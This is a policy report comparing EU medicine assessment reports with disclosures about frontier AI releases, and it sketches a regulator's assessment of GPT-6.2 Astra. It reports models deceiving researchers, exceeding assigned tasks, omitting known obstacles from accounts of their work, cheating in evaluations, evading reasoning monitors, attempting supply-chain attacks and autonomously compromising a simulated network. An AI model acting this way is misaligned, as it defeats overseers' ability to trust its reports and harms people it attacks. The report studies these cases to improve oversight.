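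These figures don't measure EPARs alone, because 30 of the studies concerned nationally authorised medicines, which have no EPAR. EMA also didn't design these pages for tracing studies, and the researchers measured whether an outcome was public, not how long it took to appear. Encouragingly, they found outcomes for 56% of studies that finished in 2018–2020, up from 25% of those that finished in 2012–2014.

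They were also much more successful with studies that regulators had imposed as a condition of authorisation (78%) than with others (34%). Eisai's safety study of everyone who receives Leqembi in the EU is one of these imposed studies, so if the pattern holds, readers have a fairly good chance of learning what regulators conclude from it.

### Requests for the documents behind a report

A reader who finds an EPAR not detailed enough can ask EMA for the documents behind it. EMA's *Guide on access to unpublished documents* (2014, last revised in March 2025) lists the most frequently requested documents, including the Rapporteurs' first assessment reports, the committee's list of questions and the company's answers. EU law gives the agency 15 working days to decide on a request, and the agency can extend this once by another 15 in exceptional cases.

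Before 2010, people who requested documents from EMA often got very little. One example is rimonabant, a weight-loss medicine that the EU authorised in 2006 and that left the market a few years later because it could cause depression and suicidal thoughts. While it was still on sale, the journal Prescrire asked EMA for the detailed report by the Swedish agency, which had led the assessment. The report assessed the company's safety data, but EMA blacked out the equivalent of 61 of its 68 pages, so Prescrire could not learn from it what the assessors thought of the medicine's harms.

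EMA had also refused to give Danish researchers the trial reports on rimonabant and another weight-loss medicine, orlistat, arguing that disclosure would harm the companies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman rejected that argument in 2010, and EMA adopted a much more open policy. According to Prescrire International, the agency then released almost everything the journal requested, about 40 items a year.

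In *Open data 5 years on*, Doshi and Jefferson (2016) tracked 12 requests they made under the new policy between January 2011 and May 2015. They asked mainly for companies' trial reports, but also for other regulatory documents, on dozens of medicines. EMA took one to 13 weeks to give a first decision. It refused four requests but allowed three of them on appeal, and eventually sent data for 11 of the 12.

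Nine of those 11 requests were complete by June 2015, after a median of 43 weeks (range 17 to 186). The service also seemed to be slowing down. In 2011 the researchers received 16 trial reports on the influenza medicine oseltamivir, more than 25,000 pages, in four batches over four months. A later request brought 22 batches in almost a year, averaging 289 pages each, and was still incomplete. Even so, the researchers described EMA as the only regulator in the world that routinely released such data, and judged that eight of the 12 requests had brought them what they asked for.

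Prescrire's experience after 2015 was worse. In February 2019 it asked EMA for an 11-page scan of one medicine's packaging and received it 91 working days later. EMA counted only 16 of those days, leaving out the 65 before it began work on the request and the 10 it allowed for the company to go to court.

The longest delay in a recent published case involved conflict-of-interest declarations, which are separate from the assessment reports. In February 2020, researchers asked EMA for the declarations of the experts behind 13 of its guidelines on how companies should test psychiatric medicines. They received the first batch in November 2022. One researcher's change of job and email address may account for about four months of this, leaving two years and five months. The declarations had once been on EMA's website, but the agency removes them after a year. The researchers received declarations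 for three guidelines. They gave up on the other ten, which dated from before 2011, because EMA warned that it might have to track down and consult former committee members.

### Queues and limits

One reason for that delay was that the team that wanted the conflict-of-interest declarations had to wait behind two other requests from the lead researcher's institution. While EMA is working on a request, it may put new ones from the same person or organisation on hold and handle them one at a time, so a researcher may have to wait for a colleague's unrelated request.

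EMA defends this system by saying that it treats requesters fairly and keeps requests from crowding out its main work of assessing medicines. In 2019, the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1608/2017/MIG*, which followed a journalist's complaint, accepted the queue as a fair solution where EMA would otherwise have to refuse requests because of the workload. Prescrire objects that drug companies and consultancies make 70% of requests, while researchers and patients suffer from the congestion. It also points out that the legal deadline does not start while a request is in the queue, so the requester has no official refusal to challenge.

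In October 2019 EMA added a second queue for requests from everyone, with exceptions for appeals and some urgent safety matters. EMA's *Reply of the European Medicines Agency* (2023) gives the reasons. The agency had lost almost 200 staff and temporary workers by the end of 2019, when it moved from London to Amsterdam. The pandemic then took up more of its staff, and requests for information rose from 7,055 in 2020 to 12,500 in 2021. In March 2021 EMA also limited each requester to five requests at a time, each for no more than two documents.

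These pressures were real, but the legal deadlines still applied. In December 2023, the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Medicines Agency (EMA) deals with requests* concluded that the automatic general queue "cannot be good administration". It also found that the limits on requests and documents were arbitrary and amounted to maladministration, because they ignored how much work a request involved.

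EMA acknowledged the finding and dropped the five-request limit in April 2024. The other limit, of two documents per request, is a requirement in one passage of the current guide and only a recommendation in another. People can now submit as many requests as they like, but EMA may still handle them one after another. A reader who wants both Rapporteurs' first reports, the list of questions, the company's clinical answers and the list of outstanding issues needs five documents, and so may have to make three requests in a row.

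The European Ombudsman (2024) noted EMA's steps to phase out the general queue, but some requests still wait a long time. Terré and colleagues requested inspection reports in December 2024 and still had no answer nine months later. EMA no longer processes requests from people outside the EU, again because of its workload, so Doshi, who worked in Maryland, would now probably have to rely on a colleague in Europe such as Jefferson.

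### How typical these cases are

These accounts come from a handful of requesters, so they can't show how long an ordinary request takes. EMA released 1,024 documents in 2020, according to Pink Sheet's *EMA Cites EU Data Protection Rules, HQ Relocation For 2020 Transparency Dip* (2021). Doshi and Jefferson often asked for very large documents. In another researcher's case, the European Ombudsman's *Decision in case 1602/2016/JAS* found EMA's pace reasonable because the request covered tens of thousands of pages. Prescrire made so many requests that the queue affected it more than most requesters. People whose requests go smoothly also have less reason to write about them.

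These delays may be unusually long, but several of their causes could affect other requesters. Anyone who makes repeated requests or works at a large university can end up in the same queue, and anyone who asks for a long trial report may receive it in batches. EMA could show how typical these waits are by publishing the median time between the submission of a request and the arrival of the last document.

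## What is published today about decisions to release frontier AI models

Unlike a new medicine, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) needs no authorisation before it goes on sale in the EU. The developer, usually a large company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, tests the model, decides whether it is safe enough to release, and writes the public account of the tests. As of December 2026, rules in the EU and California cover parts of that account, and New York will soon add its own. The US government has also begun to influence when companies release their models, but has published very little about how.

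| Document | Who writes it | Who receives the full version | What may be left out | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Developer | Nobody outside has a right to more than the published text | Anything no law requires | Usually on release day |
| EU Model Report | Developer | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | Only what national security law protects | By release, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office has an interim version |
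| EU public summary | Developer | The public gets only the summary | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information | No fixed date |
| California transparency report | Developer | The developer keeps it for five years | Trade secrets; details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | By release |
| UK institute's evaluation | AI Security Institute | The institute | Whatever the institute decides | No fixed date |

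### The developer's system card

A system card is a report that a developer publishes on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. It typically covers whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into computers, whether it deceives its users, and what the company has done to prevent misuse. Some system cards run to more than a hundred pages. A card may include results from outside testers who were given early access, but the company chooses the testers and edits the document.

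OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and other developers adopted the practice. For the next few years, developers could decide whether and when to publish one. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

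OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, the company's safety report rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a rating no earlier model had received. The rating means that the model can find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-defended systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI delayed public access and added internal controls before the launch.

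OpenAI probably would not have published that rating if it only wanted to reassure customers. But it also wrote the rating scale, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and decided that they were good enough. Readers can learn from a system card what the company found, but they usually can't check whether it ran the right tests or whether anyone at the company argued against the release.

### The EU's Model Report and its public summary

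The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Its strictest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 calculations. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, these developers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack.

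The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice. Its safety chapter applies only to the few developers of the most advanced models, according to the Commission's page on the Code. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in July 2025. A company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signatories have less administrative work, CSET notes, because regulators will assume that a company following the Code is also following the law.

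A company that has signed the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. The Code allows up to 15 more working days if the AI Office has an interim report and thinks the company is acting in good faith.

In the full Model Report, the developer must explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, describe the safety margin, and state what could make this justification fail. It must also explain how it decided to go ahead and whether outsiders contributed to the decision. The developer includes or links to any reports on the model by independent evaluators. The AI Office therefore receives much of what an outsider would need to judge the decision.

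The public may receive far less. Under the EU's Code of Practice, signatories must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and need not do so for a model that is as safe as one already assessed. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, an article by AI Frontiers, describes publication as compulsory, which is stronger than the Code's wording. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level, but need not include the company's reasons for going ahead.

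Developers do not need the AI Office's approval before they release a model, but the Office can act on what it reads. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. The Act does not require the AI Office to publish its assessment of a Model Report, so the public can't tell whether its staff found the developer's reasoning convincing.

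### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a general safety framework, and they must publish a transparency report on each new frontier model by the time they release it.

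In the transparency report, the company must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, give the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A company can put all this in its system card. SB 53 therefore requires some of what developers used to publish voluntarily, but they still write the text themselves, and no state official has to read it before the release.

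The rules on deletions are fairly strict. A company may delete trade secrets and details that could endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it deleted and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the original for five years. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. Readers can't check whether a deletion was justified, but a company that used one to hide a bad result would be taking a legal risk.

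Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. They may be the only official record of the risks of a powerful model that a company uses in its own research but never sells.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. The amended act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to write and publish a transparency report by the time they release a model, and it allows deletions on similar grounds. Companies must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act also creates a state office that will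 oversee large developers and publish a report each year. The amendments dropped the original bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which was the part that came closest to regulating the release itself.

The federal government has tried to stop such laws. A December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to act against state AI laws, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and Congress now seems less inclined to override state laws. None of the three main federal bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

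### Whether anyone has to approve a release

No law in the EU, the UK or the United States requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model. China comes closer, because since 2023 companies offering generative AI services to the Chinese public have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, this works much like a permit. The authorities publish lists of registered services but not their reasons for accepting them.

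In the United States, the formal position and the actual practice have diverged. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a review in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses them to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
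3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners.

The third step is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or "preclearance". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, interprets that clause as ruling out an AI equivalent of the US medicines regulator.

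Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure on Fable, the public version, as a ban on its use by foreigners. But both models went offline for all users worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

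On 26 June, two weeks after the controls began, OpenAI changed its plan to release GPT-5.6 to everyone and gave it only to a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had asked it to. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* recounts both events and argues that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation with a different political position, had already called the system an involuntary preapproval regime.

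It isn't clear how far the government could enforce such a regime. Just Security, a legal forum, argues that the administration could not lawfully require permits without a statute, and that the courts would quickly block any attempt. But the Commerce Department could already use its legal powers over exports without a new statute. A company with a model ready to sell may also prefer waiting a few weeks to spending months in court.

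The public has almost nothing to read about these decisions. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not release it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished by mid-October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent views.) There are good reasons to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a threshold, so developers would know whether their models faced a review.

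More outside scrutiny is planned, but it is also voluntary. On 29 September six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed a White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, and hiring them does not oblige the companies to publish the findings.

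Congress is considering firmer rules in three bills. Hashim and colleagues report that one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before a release, and that another, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

### The UK institute's evaluations

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body founded in 2023, publishes the nearest thing to a regulator's report. Its staff test frontier models, and it publishes many of the results under its own name. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the institute's mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks, and states that the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years. The institute cannot approve or block a release, and it relies on developers' cooperation for access to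 unreleased models.

On 1 December 2026 the institute published its results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network. Evaluators use such networks, known as cyber ranges, to test safely whether a model can break into a realistic system. In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small and weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger defences, and its builders did not deliberately leave a way in.

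The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models took over a simulated network without human help in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

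The institute disclosed three limits of the test. Its staff switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer could do. No security team was defending the network, though a real company might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than the designers intended. Readers can take these limits into account, although it's hard to tell how much the error mattered without a second set of runs.

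The institute concluded that the result supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both models. This is valuable because an organisation with no commercial interest has checked a developer's most alarming claim about its own product. The result can't show whether the release was a good decision, since that depends mainly on how well the safeguards work when they are switched on.

The evaluation was also published only after the models were released, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra and about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute may have told OpenAI or the British government its findings much earlier, but the public had no independent account of this test when the models came out.

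These reports usually cover one risk each. The institute's December report examines hacking but does not cover biological weapons. A separate report from 28 September found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists the September report and many others on single topics, such as persuasion or whether models would sabotage safety research.

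In late 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published two broader "pre-deployment" evaluations, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Each covered several kinds of capability. As of late October 2026, the list has no later report with that label. The institute still tests some models before release. In November 2025, for example, it described alignment tests (checks on whether a model behaves as its developers intend) on an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5. But it seems to have moved away from publishing one overall account of a new model.

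The December report covers only OpenAI's models, though the institute expects to test other companies' models later. Readers can't yet compare GPT-6.2 Astra with its main rivals on Zero Energy, and the lack of a published result doesn't mean a model is safer.

The institute has been open about problems with its own testing. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, which makes some scores harder to interpret. Later it disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It followed this in October with an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

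When the institute published its first trends report in December 2025, the UK government said that the report assessed what AI systems could do in controlled tests, not real-world risks. To judge a release, a reader would also need to know how likely misuse is, how well the safeguards hold, what benefits the model brings, and who decided that the balance of benefits and risks was acceptable. The institute's evaluations answer at most parts of the first two questions.

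### The model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October.

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a more detailed report by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions that went beyond its assigned tasks. These faults are especially worrying in a model designed to work alone, because nobody may be watching when they occur.

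OpenAI gave up GPT-6.1 Astra, a product it could have sold, apparently without an order from any public authority. This suggests that its internal standards affect its decisions. But outsiders know about the decision mainly from a few remarks by the company and from newspaper reports. OpenAI does not appear to have published a system card or any other assessment of the model, so readers don't know which tests the model failed, by how much, or what results it needed to pass.

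The transparency rules do not fill this gap, because California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model, and the EU Code requires a Model Report only for a model that goes on the market. If OpenAI used GPT-6.1 Astra in its own work and assessed the catastrophic risks of doing so, it would have to send California a summary of the assessment, but the public would have no right to see that summary.

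The missing assessment still matters to people who use OpenAI's later models. In November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, the next model in the series. With a published account of what went wrong in GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders could have run the same tests on GPT-6.2 Astra and seen whether OpenAI had fixed the faults.

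## What a regulator-written public assessment would mean for frontier AI

When a company withdraws a medicine during assessment, EMA publishes the last report the committee adopted, if there is one. No law required a public body to assess GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders had no report of this kind to ask for. Several organisations have suggested that a regulator should assess AI models before release, usually with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as their example. The most detailed of these comparisons are mainly about the power to stop a release and contain much less on what the regulator should publish.

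### Proposals modelled on medicines regulation

*Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, draws on interviews with 20 experts. Its main example is the FDA's review of the riskiest medical devices, which a company can't sell until it has shown that they are safe and effective. The institute wants a similar approval gate for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, just before a developer makes them widely available. The developer would have to submit outside audits, the results of small-scale trials, and reports from testers who had tried to make the model misbehave. There is no agreement yet on what counts as a safe result, so the regulator would start with light requirements and tighten them as it learned.

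The AI Now Institute (2024), an American research group, is more doubtful about a gate at that point. It argues that the FDA's approach works best for a finished application, because the regulator can test it for a specific use, and it foresees "potentially intractable challenges" in applying the approach to the underlying model. The Ada Lovelace Institute answers that the risks may already have spread by the time a hospital or a bank builds on a model. It proposes that the regulator of foundation models handle risks that arise in any setting, and that existing agencies handle those that depend on the setting. That division seems sensible, because whether a model gives bad medical advice depends largely on how a hospital uses it, while any customer might exploit a model's ability to break into networks.

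The AI Now Institute drew lessons from medicines regulation in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), a report that grew out of a project on scrutiny before sale. The FDA requires manufacturers to prove that their drugs are safe, and the institute points out that the agency can vary what counts as proof from one kind of product to another.

The most careful analysis of the obstacles comes from two Harvard researchers, Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?* They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. For medicines, this works because several conditions hold:

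- the regulator can tell what the product is and who makes it
- researchers know most of the harms to look for and how to measure them
- companies can't easily hide a trial or a new drug
- there are few enough companies to supervise

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet. Anyone with access to a model's parameters can retrain it or connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say when it has become a new product. A rejected drug goes unused, but someone could steal and use a rejected model, so the risk begins before release. Developers in countries with weaker rules could also undermine a strict regime elsewhere. They think the two biggest problems are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, but they don't regard these problems as permanent. American drug law began in 1906 without the power to block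 new drugs, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and calls for serious consideration of approval regulation. It makes three urgent recommendations and separately lists others that governments should pursue before applying approval regulation to frontier models. The MONITOR Act, now in Congress, would require approval before release.

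Other researchers have worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The EU's Model Report resembles a safety case. The developer makes the argument in both, whereas an EPAR is closer to a regulator's assessment of such an argument.

These proposals offer little on publication. Carpenter and Ezell do not discuss published assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions that the FDA sees a great deal of company data but releases only a summary of safety and efficacy after approval. That is true of medical devices, the institute's main example, but the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports on many new drugs. The 16 recommendations in the institute's summary would require developers to document and disclose a good deal, but none would require the regulator to publish its own reasons.

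### What has to exist first

An EPAR explains a regulatory decision, and no EU official has to make one before a frontier model goes on sale. But the AI Office receives Model Reports and can restrict a model, so its staff presumably form a view of each report, even if only that no action is needed. The Office could publish that view without needing a new power to block releases, although the AI Act's confidentiality rules would limit how much of the company's material it could reproduce.

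Such a report would carry less weight than an EPAR. Carpenter and Ezell argue that testing and veto power strengthen each other. Companies run more tests, and follow the regulator's methods more closely, because the regulator can keep the product off the market. A company that expects to submit many more products also has reason to maintain a good reputation with the regulator. AI developers release models often, so that incentive could be strong if the AI Office's opinion affected their sales.

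The regulator also needs a standard. Under EU law, EMA's committee judges whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks. AI law has no equivalent. "High" and "Critical" are OpenAI's own categories, and the EU Code lets each developer argue for the level of risk it finds acceptable. The medicines standard would not be enough for AI, because the patient who takes a drug usually gets both the benefit and the side effects, while a company attacked with an AI model may never have used it. An AI regulator would have to decide how much risk to outsiders the users' benefits can justify. That question is as much political as scientific, so assessors can't answer it on their own when writing a report.

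The EU's Model Report could serve as the dossier, but its readers can't tell whether it is complete. According to Carpenter and Ezell, a clinical trial is hard to conceal because it involves hospitals, professional bodies and a regulator that has registered the drug. An AI developer could run the same test fifty times in private and submit only the best result. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to do further research once it has approved a drug and lost its leverage. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study which found that the makers of drugs approved in 2008 had fulfilled only 31% of their research commitments five years later.

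The last requirement is staff who can challenge the developer. The FDA had about 18,000 employees in 2022, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, and an annual budget of about $8 billion, roughly half of it from company fees. An AI regulator would need far fewer people to write public assessments, because EMA publishes about a hundred EPARs a year and developers release far fewer frontier models. Independent experts may be harder to find than funding. Over five years, about a quarter of FDA advisory committee members had conflicts of interest, and the agency often waived its rule against their taking part because it needed their knowledge. In AI, expertise is even more concentrated in a few companies.

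### Design rules from the defects of EPARs

The EPAR studies suggest several rules for anyone setting up such reports. These rules are inferences, and neither the Ada Lovelace Institute nor Carpenter and Ezell propose them as a set.

Assessors should complete a fixed checklist for every main test. For almost a third of the main studies of orphan medicines, the EPAR gave no measure of how much the results varied. For an AI test, the checklist should include the exact model version, the number of attempts, the tools and computing budget, whether the safeguards were on, and the range of results. The number of attempts matters because a few runs leave the success rate uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK institute's simulated network in all 12 attempts, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still runs from about 74% to 100%. An editor should also check that assessors complete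 the checklist consistently, since EPARs on copies of the same antibody varied twofold in coverage despite a common template.

A public assessment should separate facts from judgements, as EMA's template already requires. For example, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than a predecessor in its safety overview for the model. A regulator assessing that claim should first give both models' results and then explain whether the difference matters.

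The developer should register its main tests, and the results it would accept, before it runs them, and the regulator should report every one. EMA's overview of Besremi left out the failed primary endpoint. The FDA and device companies already agree on endpoints before a trial, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute. When an AI model fails to carry out an attack, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have tried hard enough. The regulator would therefore have to report separately on dangerous tasks the model completed, safeguards that broke, and tests that did not work. It should also publish a report when a developer abandons a model after assessment has begun, because otherwise the worst results would be the least likely to reach the public.

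Inspectors should visit the developer. The report should give the number and grade of their findings and explain whether each one makes a result unreliable. In EPARs on refused and withdrawn medicines, assessors often gave no grade. An AI inspector could check the test logs, confirm that the company tested the model it released, and look for test questions in the training data. If nobody inspected the company, the report should say so, because when an EPAR doesn't mention an inspection, there may have been a clean one or none at all.

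For each uncertainty, the assessment should state the four elements that researchers proposed for EPARs: its cause, the effect in doubt, the type of doubt and what the regulator did about it. Adding how much the doubt affects the decision would fill a gap in that scheme. The assessment should also keep doubts that assessors stopped pursuing without resolving, which EMA's instructions allow its assessors to delete.

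Someone who did not write the public summary should check it against the full report. Most of EMA's overviews of new cancer medicines did not mention that there was no evidence of longer survival. The summary of an AI assessment should always include any main test that the model or its safeguards failed, and the most important unknown. The regulator should then test the text on ordinary readers, as companies must do with package leaflets.

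If the experts disagree, the report should give the number of votes on each side and the minority's reasons. A dissent shows only the disagreement that remains at the end, so the regulator should also publish its questions and the developer's answers. Objections from the developer's staff would stay hidden unless the law required the developer to include them in the dossier.

Finally, a deadline in days should replace "immediately", and each later change should have a date and an explanation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) already has a change log. Its entries for 9 September, six days after publication, clarify how some tests related to the model's training and expand on the limitations of the results. A regulator could also give every test a permanent number. Official documents on medicines rarely give a safety study's number, so its results are hard to trace.

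### An outline for GPT-6.2 Astra

GPT-6.2 Astra is a useful test case because both its developer and a public institute have published evidence about it. The outline below illustrates how the EPAR's structure could apply to the model, but it is not an official format.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the model's data and training, its use inside the company, its dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary on the card, quotes the company's ratings and lists its seven headline findings, several of which are unfavourable. OpenAI reported that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A regulator would therefore start from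 a company document that already discloses unfavourable results.

| Part of the report | What public sources could supply | What outsiders can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Product and uses | Launch date, prices, intended work | What customers actually use it for |
| Data and training | The developer's description | The full training data and methods |
| Benefits | Test scores, compared with other models | The complete set of test runs, including unpublished ones |
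| Hacking | "Critical" rating; the UK institute's test | How much real misuse the developer has detected |
| Biological and chemical weapons | "High" rating | Details too sensitive to publish |
| AI research | "High" rating, the first for a model OpenAI has released | How far the model speeds up OpenAI's own work |
| Behaviour and monitoring | More omissions; better evasion of monitors in some tests | Full records of the model's work inside the company |
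| Safeguards | The main types, and some known weaknesses | How often customers get round them |
| Inspection | Nothing | Test logs and the company's internal checks |
| Balance and dissent | OpenAI's decision to release | Objections inside OpenAI; any government's private view |

The first difficulty is deciding which uses to assess. An EPAR assesses a medicine for a particular disease in particular patients, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* offers the model "for your hardest projects". No assessor could test every hard project. The regulator could instead assess types of access, such as public use with all safeguards, use by approved security researchers with fewer restrictions, and use inside OpenAI. The balance of benefits and risks may differ a good deal between them. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026),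 OpenAI says that the stricter cyber safeguards may hinder some legitimate security testing. As with Leqembi, a product too risky for everyone might be acceptable for a smaller group under strict conditions.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) summarises OpenAI's figures for the benefits. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5. It was also much cheaper to run, costing under a third as much as GPT-6 Astra and a twentieth as much as Fable. But Fable's published result excludes nine tasks that used a fallback model. An assessor would ask OpenAI to compare GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable on the same tasks, as IQWiG asked whether two groups of diabetes patients had received comparable treatment.

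OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialised model, includes a section of "beneficial capability evaluations" on subjects such as medicinal chemistry and genomics. A regulator should be able to ask for similar evidence on a general model's main uses and present it alongside the risks. However, tests of this kind don't show whether customers do better work.

An effects table for GPT-6.2 Astra might then begin as follows.

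| Effect | Result | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Professional work, Agents' Last Exam | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra | Whether the score predicts useful work |
| Scientific work, Terminal-Bench-Science | 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra | The same |
| Taking over a hardened simulated network | Every completed run; the same for GPT-6 Astra, none for GPT-5.6 Sol | Safeguards off, no defenders, extra access at the start |
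| Leaving out known obstacles | More likely than GPT-6 Astra | How often customers are misled |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests | Whether it would happen in ordinary use |
| Resisting prompts designed to defeat its safeguards | Worse at first; OpenAI then adjusted what the model refuses | How much of the weakness remains |

The network test shows how much the choice of comparator matters. The new model adds no measurable danger compared with GPT-6 Astra, because both succeeded every time, but it adds much more compared with GPT-5.6 Sol. If assessors compared each model only with the one before it, a series of small or undetected increases could add up to a large risk that no report described. They should therefore keep an older model in the table as a fixed point of comparison.

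The section on uncertainties would have to explain how signs that the model recognises tests affect the evidence, and what the developer must do about them. With invented numbers and measures, an entry might read: "In 30 of 200 behaviour tests, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test. Its good conduct in those tests may therefore not predict its conduct in ordinary use. By 1 March, OpenAI must compare the results with records of ordinary use. Until then, it must not let the model run for more than a day without human review." A customer could act on this entry, and an outsider could check in March whether OpenAI had complied.

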